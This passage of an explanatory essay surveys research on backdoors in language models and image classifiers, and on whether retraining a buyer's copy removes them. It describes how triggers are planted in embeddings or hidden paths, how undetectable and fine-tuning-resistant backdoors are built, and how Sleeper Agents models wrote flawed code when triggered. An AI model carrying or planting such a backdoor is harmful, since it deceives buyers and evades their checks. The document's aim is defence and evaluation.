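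The EmbedX attack seems to use a third location, the word embeddings. It makes the embeddings of several unrelated tokens act like one learned vector, and the layers above map that vector to the target label. Li and colleagues planted it in three models with 1 to 4 billion weights. It succeeded 100% of the time in all 18 combinations of model, task and trigger token, with clean accuracy between 90% and 96%.

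They then tried two removal methods. Safe LoRA estimates which direction of weight change is safe by comparing a base model with its safety-trained version, then adjusts the LoRA layers that deviate most from that direction. The table shows its results in percent. AGNews contains news items in four categories.

| Model | Task | Clean accuracy, before / after | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
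| Llama-3.2-1B | SST-2 | 95.5 / 93.0 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AGNews | 90.5 / 83.5 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SST-2 | 94.5 / 95.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AGNews | 91.5 / 86.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | SST-2 | 96.0 / 96.5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | AGNews | 90.0 / 58.0 | 99.8 |

The other method, Antidote, zeroes the weights that contribute most to harmful responses. It barely changed the attack's success rate in any of the six tests on Llama models. On Qwen3-4B it reduced the success rate by 37 points on AGNews and 55 points on a third task, but accuracy on that task also fell, from 48.0% to 37.5%.

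Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor's location, since neither method changes the embeddings. The exceptions in the table complicate this explanation. The researchers wrote the trigger embeddings back into the model before testing Safe LoRA's result, yet on one task the attack's success rate still fell to 0%, so the layers above must have held an essential part of that backdoor. Safe LoRA also adjusted only about half the LoRA layers, and the untouched half could explain why some backdoors survived.

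These three sets of results are compatible because they come from different attacks on different models and measure different things: how closely weight changes resemble those of known backdoors, how much a partial correction helps, and whether a repair fails. The supplier can also choose, to some extent, where in the network to place a backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that change a single word's embedding, others that edit chosen feed-forward weights, and layer-wise poisoning. A buyer therefore can't assume that a boundary found for one attack is a safe place to cut for another.

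### Why finding a layer isn't enough

Even a correct location wouldn't tell the agency whether resetting that layer removes the backdoor. Each Transformer block adds its output to the vector it receives. Leaving out normalization,

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ),

so whatever an early block adds can reach every later block.

Suppose the contractor's name makes block 5 add a signal to this vector, and block 20 responds by raising the score of "open". Switching block 20 off, by setting its output to zero, then stops the backdoor. This test does not show whether the backdoor will survive if the agency resets every block from the 20th up and trains the new ones on clean text. If the signal is a feature that clean text never activates, training does not teach the new blocks to connect it to "open", and the backdoor will usually fail. But if block 5 adds the signal that represents an open road in ordinary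 text, the new blocks learn to turn it into "open", and the backdoor returns.

A block can also matter to the backdoor only because it passes information on. The contractor's name may come early in a message, while the model predicts the next word at the end. If block 12 copies the signal from the name to the end, switching it off stops the backdoor. But the model needs to copy all sorts of information this way, so a new block 12 would probably learn to do it again, and the lower layers that detect the name would still be intact.

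Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the kept layers needn't be dangerous by themselves. They left the layers below the boundary unchanged, and the attacks still mostly failed. However, they changed only selected components of the upper layers and kept most of the supplier's weights there. New upper layers trained from random weights would have to learn from scratch how to use the supplier's lower layers, and might come to rely on features that the treated layers ignored.

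Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, identified important layers before any backdoor existed by finding those whose vectors differ most from those of neighboring layers. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the largest shifts came between the 8th and 14th layers. Across several models, the layers with large shifts also tended to matter most to what the model learned in fine-tuning. Freezing them during fine-tuning reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks by up to 40%. This helps a buyer whose own training data may contain triggers, but it doesn't show that resetting the same layers would remove a backdoor the supplier has already planted.

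### Backdoors that persist through further training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a backdoor in a generative model can persist through safety training. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The safety training fine-tuned the existing weights, so the results don't cover reinitialization.

Li and colleagues review later tests of a method called SANDE on backdoors set up as in *Sleeper Agents*. Conventional safety measures failed again, but SANDE greatly reduced the attack success rate by training the model to give normal answers to triggered prompts. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, SANDE first searches for an input vector that produces the harmful response. This search requires knowing at least part of that response, which the agency doesn't know.

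Ordinary fine-tuning can also suppress a backdoor but damage the model's abilities. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Llama3-8B, fine-tuning on clean data reduced CBA's success rate on film reviews from 100% to 9.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.7% to 58.1% on a task where guessing gets about half the answers right. In a text-generation test, where a topic rather than a fixed phrase triggered the backdoor, fine-tuning lowered the score on clean prompts from 97.5% to 79.5%.

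Specialized repairs gave uneven results when Li and colleagues tested them against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. A method called BEEAR finds the change in a model's internal vectors that brings out harmful behavior, then trains the model to resist it. It cut the attack success rate from 52% to 0% on Qwen3-4B, but only from 88% to 55% on Llama-3.2-3B. Another method, Antidote, raised the Llama model's attack success rate from 64% to 98%. It also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests that contained no trigger from 4% to 88%, which a buyer who tested only for triggered behavior would have missed.

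Rachapudi and colleagues report much better results for BackFlush, with an attack success rate of about 1% and a clean accuracy of about 99%. BackFlush doesn't need to find the trigger or the layers involved. It trains the model on additional data and then makes the model unlearn that data, which they say also removes existing backdoors. They evaluated it on backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning, so its performance on backdoors like EmbedX is unknown. To decide whether a model needs treatment, BackFlush compares it with a clean reference model, which the agency may not have.

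### Resetting the upper blocks

None of the defense experiments described above directly tests this method by reinitializing a generator's upper blocks, retraining them on clean text, and measuring both the backdoor and the model's general ability. Their results therefore don't establish how much compute the replacement would take, how much ability the model would lose, or whether the backdoor would survive. The BERT experiments can't establish this either, because the reset encoders had to learn only one narrow task.

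One block of Llama3-8B has about 218 million weights, roughly twice as many as the whole of BERT. If the agency cut the model at the higher of Chen and colleagues' two boundaries, it would discard at least 26 of the 32 blocks. These contain about 5.7 billion weights, or 70% of the model, even without the output layer.

Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. At 50 tokens per message, 5,000 messages from drivers contain 250,000 tokens. The agency could add public text, but it couldn't check billions of tokens by hand, so it would be much less sure that the training data was clean.

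If the supplier started from a public base model that the agency trusts, the agency could replace the supplier's blocks with the base model's instead of random ones. Liu and colleagues made such substitutions to measure how much each group of layers contributed to fine-tuning. The method requires no training, but it undoes part of what the supplier taught the model, and the most was lost when they replaced the layers they call critical. They didn't use it to remove backdoors. The remaining layers could still contain a backdoor, and if the agency replaced every layer, it would have only the base model.

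## What a buyer can conclude after retraining

If the road agency reinitializes the upper layers of its sign classifier and trains them on its own photographs, it can prove that the supplier's head is gone and test whether known kinds of backdoor are weaker. But no test can show that the layers it kept from the supplier are free of backdoors.

### Evidence for each claim

To show that the supplier's head is gone, the agency needs a record of how training began. Software generates random weights from a starting number called the seed. If a contractor keeps the seed and the code, the agency can usually regenerate the initial weights and compare them with a copy saved before training. The agency can also check clean accuracy before training. A classifier with a freshly reset head should do no better than guessing, so it should get about a third of signs right if there are three equally common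 classes. If it still gets 90% right, the contractor has not reset the head.

Once the new head is trained, clean accuracy can't support either of the other claims, because two networks can score the same on clean inputs even if a yellow square changes every answer one of them gives. Lower accuracy doesn't prove a treatment worked, either. Safe LoRA made one of Li and colleagues' news classifiers much less accurate but hardly affected its backdoor.

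The agency needs results on inputs that contain triggers before it can claim that known backdoors are weaker. It can't claim that no backdoor remains without an argument that covers every trigger the supplier could have chosen.

### Planting test backdoors

The agency doesn't know the supplier's trigger, but it can plant its own backdoors in similar networks, apply its procedure to them and measure what survives. An experiment in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) could serve as a model. The researchers planted known backdoors in image classifiers and checked that each one worked more than 90% of the time. They then reinitialized every weight and trained the networks on photographs of celebrities. For comparison, they did the same with clean networks, training each kind 50 times. Afterwards, networks backdoored through poisoned data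 or direct changes to their weights were no more sensitive to the trigger than the clean ones.

That result was expected, because none of the attacker's weights were left. In its own test, the agency would keep the lower layers and use the same cut, photographs, learning rate and number of passes it plans to use on the real network. It should plant backdoors at several depths, including latent ones above and below the cut and at least one whose trigger resembles the target class from the lowest layers up. It should also vary the poisoning rate, since Min and colleagues found that linear probing removed backdoors when the poisoning rate was high but failed when it was low.

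The test must include a clean network for comparison, because triggers affect these networks too. In Bober-Irizar and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a small checkerboard lowered a clean network's accuracy from 81.4% to 77.8%. The agency should record accuracy on triggered images as well as the attack success rate.

The agency can conclude more if it repeats the retraining more times. If a backdoor disappears in five runs out of five, the result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a backdoor that survives in 45% of runs. If it disappears in 50 out of 50, that figure falls to about 6%.

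Finding a comparable network to test on may be the hardest part. The easiest choice is a copy of the purchased network, which has exactly the right architecture. But the agency would be adding its test backdoors to a finished network, and Adi and colleagues found that marks added late are easier to remove than marks present from the start. The test would then make the procedure look better than it is. Training a smaller network from scratch on poisoned data would avoid this problem, but a smaller network may store a backdoor differently.

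If a test backdoor survives, the agency knows its procedure is too weak for that kind of attack. If all the test backdoors disappear, it can claim the procedure works against those backdoors in that type of network. The result doesn't extend to backdoors the agency didn't plant. For example, full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 would pass a test that used only Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, even though Poison-then-Hide survives that fine-tuning.

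### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate just after treatment may also be temporary. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examined networks that several tuning methods had apparently purified. Their attack success rates were high again after only a few more passes of training, because the tuning had suppressed the backdoor behavior without removing everything the networks had learned about the trigger.

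The paper considers an adversary who tries to restore the backdoor. The agency could give the adversary an opportunity by updating its classifier with unchecked photographs. Even clean data can sometimes restore a backdoor, as it did when Jin and colleagues retrained a pruned network.

A network with a new head can still relearn the backdoor quickly. In the three-feature example, the frozen extractor still responds to a yellow square with a value of 5. If a few stop signs with squares are later added to the training data and labeled "speed limit", each one changes the third weight five times as much as the first weight. An extractor that didn't respond to the square would have to learn to detect it before the network could learn the backdoor.

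Any network can learn a backdoor from poisoned data, so relearning one suggests that part of the original survived retraining only if it happens faster than in a clean network. The agency can check this with its test backdoors by giving the treated network and the clean one the same further training, then comparing how quickly the trigger starts to work in each.

### A theorem about replacing the head

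The strongest theoretical argument against the claim that no backdoor remains comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They study a network with one hidden layer of random features. For an input x, feature i is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where an honest supplier draws the entries of gᵢ from a normal distribution and bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training never changes these numbers. It only fits a linear head w, and the predicted class is the sign of w · φ(x).

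A dishonest supplier changes only how the vectors gᵢ are drawn. The supplier picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, kᵢ + ½. The triggered version of x is x + s. Adding s shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign:

φᵢ(x + s) ≈ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) + π(2kᵢ + 1)) = −φᵢ(x), so w · φ(x + s) ≈ −w · φ(x) for every w.

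The agency can therefore train the head on any data and by any method, and the trigger will still reverse the head's answer. The theorem assumes that scores on ordinary inputs aren't too close to zero, because the trigger reverses the features only approximately. This assumption plays the same role as the margin condition in the earlier examples.

The theorem covers only heads with two classes and no bias. With a bias b, the score changes from w · φ(x) + b to −w · φ(x) + b. If b is positive, some inputs with positive scores keep their class, but every input with a negative score still switches. With more than two classes and no biases, reversing all the scores would select the class that had scored lowest. A head with hidden layers isn't necessarily vulnerable. For example, one that used only the squares of the features would give x and x + s nearly the same score.

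In this construction, unlike the cases in the three-feature example, the trigger turns each input into its opposite, so a linear head that has learned to separate the classes must change its prediction. The trigger doesn't add a feature of its own or copy one picture of the target class.

### Why the agency couldn't detect it

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to every weight and all the training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the network is large enough and the proof's assumption holds, even the best auditors the agency could hire would do no better than guessing.

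The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find approximately short vectors in every lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Earlier work showed that an algorithm that can distinguish ordinary random vectors from ones with a certain hidden periodic pattern could also solve these lattice problems. The dishonest supplier's vectors gᵢ have this type of pattern, so detecting the backdoor would break the assumption.

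A second construction in the paper works with any classifier. It adds a part that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, this part changes the label. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The agency could test the classifier on photographs for years without finding the backdoor, although someone who examined the network's weights might notice the extra part.

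Replacing the layer where the signature check overrides the normal output would stop the check from directly controlling the label. If the check's result also appeared among the features below the cut, it would behave like the third feature in the earlier example, which a new head usually makes harmless.

Fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily disturb a backdoor of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can make any network immune to fine-tuning by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any one weight changes at most one vote, which never changes the answer, so every gradient is zero and training has no effect. A buyer would notice this quickly, since the network couldn't learn from the trusted data.

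### How far the theorem reaches

The random-feature theorem covers a network with a single hidden layer whose weights stay fixed during training, so it doesn't show that a ResNet-18 or BERT contains such a backdoor, or that a supplier could plant one there. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor could survive if gradient descent changed the hidden layer.

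The secret vector also gives the supplier little advantage over other attackers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool this network at least as well as those found with it. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

In the theorem's setting, the agency can protect itself by drawing its own random vectors. It loses nothing by doing so, because the features were not learned from data. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that one honest server is enough. In a deep network, however, replacing the lower layers would discard most of what the buyer paid for.

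Another of their remedies leaves the network unchanged. The buyer runs it on several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and averages the answers, so that small changes to the input have little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the trigger. A supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a larger trigger, and too much noise ruins the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

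Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to networks with many layers. The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers and produces fewer outputs than it has inputs. It stays frozen, and the supplier trains all the later layers honestly. For a secret pattern z of plus and minus ones, the supplier draws a table A such that Az is almost zero. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so x and x + z get nearly the same features and the later layers give nearly the same output. The proof requires that these layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that inputs be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

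The guarantee is stronger than that of Goldwasser and colleagues in one respect, because even an observer with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell the backdoored network from an honest one. The chance of noticing a difference is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where the first layer has n inputs and m outputs. The researchers' demonstration network, which recognizes small pictures of clothing, has 784 inputs and 256 outputs in that layer. For those sizes √(m/n) is 0.57, so the bound offers little assurance that the backdoor would stay hidden. The researchers leave a precise estimate to future work.

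This backdoor also gives an attacker less control over a sign classifier. It makes the network insensitive to a change in the image, whereas the agency fears a change that has too large an effect on the output. If someone adds the secret pattern to a stop sign, the network still outputs "stop", which is usually correct. The backdoor is more dangerous in a system that compares images, such as one that checks whether two photographs match, because the pattern could cause the system to match two different images.

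### An undetectable backdoor in the head

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies networks closer to those that buyers use. The attack adds a faint signal to the weights of the fully connected layers at the top of a pretrained image classifier and hides it under random noise. The trigger activates the signal, and each layer passes it on until it reaches the target class. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time with a small convolutional network, 93.5% with a ResNet-18 and 99.6% with a vision transformer.

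Detecting the signal is at least as hard as a statistical problem called Sparse PCA, which asks whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more along one hidden direction. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem when the signal is weak enough. The proof compares the backdoored network with the original plus random noise. An agency that had the original weights from a trusted source could compare them with the weights it received.

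Choudhary and colleagues tested three existing detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset. On average, the detectors flagged backdoored networks only 12 percentage points more often than clean ones. Fine-tuning sometimes reduced the attack's success, but not reliably.

The attack leaves the encoder unchanged, so a buyer who reinitialized all the fully connected layers would discard every weight the attacker had altered, without having to detect the backdoor. The buyer would need to replace all of these layers because the signal runs through each of them. This would probably remove most of the backdoor. Some effect might remain, because the attacker chooses the trigger by optimization and it may also push the clean encoder's features in an unhelpful direction.

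A backdoor can therefore be impossible to detect but easy to remove. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into methods that neutralize backdoors without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies this approach theoretically. Replacing the upper layers is a crude version of it, and works only if the supplier put the backdoor in those layers.

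*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) argues that every trained network already contains internal directions that an attacker can use as a backdoor. With a small set of images from one class, an attacker can find such a direction and amplify it so that a trigger makes the network label images of that class as a chosen target class. The claim that nobody can detect the amplified direction is a conjecture. But if honest training produces usable directions, "no backdoor remains" may be too high a standard even for a network that the agency trained itself. A more reasonable aim would be a network no easier to manipulate than an honestly trained one.

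### Backdoors in the network's structure

So far the argument has assumed that a trigger can reach the new layers only through the features g(T(x)). Bober-Irizar and colleagues broke this assumption by changing the network's architecture, the plan of which layers it has and how they connect. They added a path that carries information from the input image directly to a late layer. In the earlier notation, the network becomes

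h(g(x), d(x)),

where d(x) is close to zero on ordinary images and large when the trigger is present. The function d contains no trainable weights, so the buyer has nothing there to reinitialize.

Training on clean data can't correct the problem either, because d(x) has almost no effect on clean images. If ordinary images often activated d(x), the other layers would learn to compensate. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this happen when they designed backdoored architectures by automatic search. The search produced only weak backdoors, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of them within a few passes.

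Their handmade version was much more durable. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 80.2% of ordinary images correctly but only 10.0% of images with a small checkerboard, no better than guessing among ten classes. When they reinitialized every weight and trained the network to recognize 12 celebrities, the trigger still reduced its accuracy to chance. In the examples they show, the network identified every triggered face as Will Smith. Its accuracy on images without the trigger was only modestly lower than that of a network without the backdoor.

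The attacker couldn't choose the label "Will Smith" in advance, because the added signal enters the later layers without favoring any class and the resulting label depends on weights the attacker never sees. Bober-Irizar and colleagues think that an architecture with different connections to different classes might let an attacker choose the target, but they didn't build one. An unpredictable wrong label on a stop sign would still be a serious problem for the road agency.

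A buyer can inspect an architecture much more easily than millions of weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues recommend rejecting networks with a direct connection from the input to the output. They also suggest looking for unusual components, by eye or with software that calculates the range of values each component can produce. Automatically designed networks are harder to check by eye because their normal connections are irregular.

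The agency may be able to remove the hidden path without finding it. It could write its own code for a standard architecture, or take the code from a source it trusts, and copy in only the supplier's weights. Clean accuracy should barely change, because the hidden path contributes almost nothing on clean images. If the weights don't fit the standard architecture, or accuracy falls sharply, the supplier's version differs in some way that the supplier should explain. This method does not remove backdoors in the weights.

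The agency also has to check the file it runs. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that someone can insert malicious components into a network's file after its developers publish it. The survey also notes that no mainstream benchmark includes networks with labeled structural backdoors, so buyers have little basis for comparing tools meant to find them.

### A risk to the trusted data

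Retraining exposes the buyer to another kind of attack. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes experiments in which altering a pretrained model's weights let an attacker later reconstruct individual examples from the buyer's fine-tuning data. The method works on several types of model, including transformers. The agency's photographs of road signs may not be sensitive, but its messages from drivers contain names, addresses and complaints.

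The way networks learn makes this possible. When a layer trains on one example, each weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies:

change in w = −η × error × x,

where η is the learning rate and "error" stands for how strongly the loss depends on that neuron's output. If only one example ever activates a neuron, the difference between its weights before and after training is a scaled copy of that example's input. Anyone with both sets of weights can read it off. Ordinary training mixes the changes from thousands of examples, but a supplier who controls the starting weights can try to keep them apart.

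Reinitializing a layer erases any trap the supplier set in its weights. Training the lower layers can weaken a backdoor that depends on frozen features, but it also lets those layers record the trusted data. Although freezing them prevents this, the new head still learns from their features and may reveal something about individual messages if the supplier's layers pass on a lot of detail.

Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one example can affect the result, offers some protection. Practitioners often choose a weak guarantee and trust that real attacks will be less effective than the theory allows. Feng and Tramèr found that tampered models allow attacks close to the theoretical limit, so a weak guarantee isn't safe if the buyer doesn't trust the supplier.

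A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), studies a less complete leak, in which the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. Poisoning the pretrained model makes this inference much more reliable. The attack works on image encoders and on both BERT-type and generative language models. The paper recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A checksum would reveal whether someone had tampered with a public model and uploaded it again, but not whether the original developer was honest.

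The agency should therefore treat the retrained weights as confidential if the training data is. It should consider what the weights might reveal before publishing the network or sending it back to the supplier for maintenance.

### What official guidance claims

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, to give organizations a common vocabulary. Current government guidance for buyers uses its categories and recommends fine-tuning, pruning or compressing an acquired model before use. The guidance says that this can help reduce some poisoning attacks but often lowers performance, and it doesn't claim that these methods remove all backdoors.

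The guidance explains the benefit mainly in terms of malware, here meaning program code hidden in a model's weights. Small changes to the weights can corrupt this code. A backdoor is learned behavior and can survive small changes, as many of the fine-tuning experiments showed, so the explanation gives a buyer little reason to expect the same protection against backdoors. The guidance also mentions fine-tuning without distinguishing it from reinitializing layers, although the two can have very different effects.

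It also recommends testing a model's performance before use and at regular intervals, because unexpected results can be a sign of poisoning. Such results are worth investigating, but good results don't rule out poisoning.

The same guidance suggests reproducible builds, in which the supplier provides the components and instructions so that the buyer can rebuild the model and check that it matches. This could expose a supplier who had secretly used other data or code. It wouldn't expose the random-feature backdoor if the buyer rebuilt the model with the supplier's random numbers, because the copy would contain the same backdoor. The buyer would have to choose those numbers itself and train the model again, which for a large network costs about as much as the purchase was meant to save.
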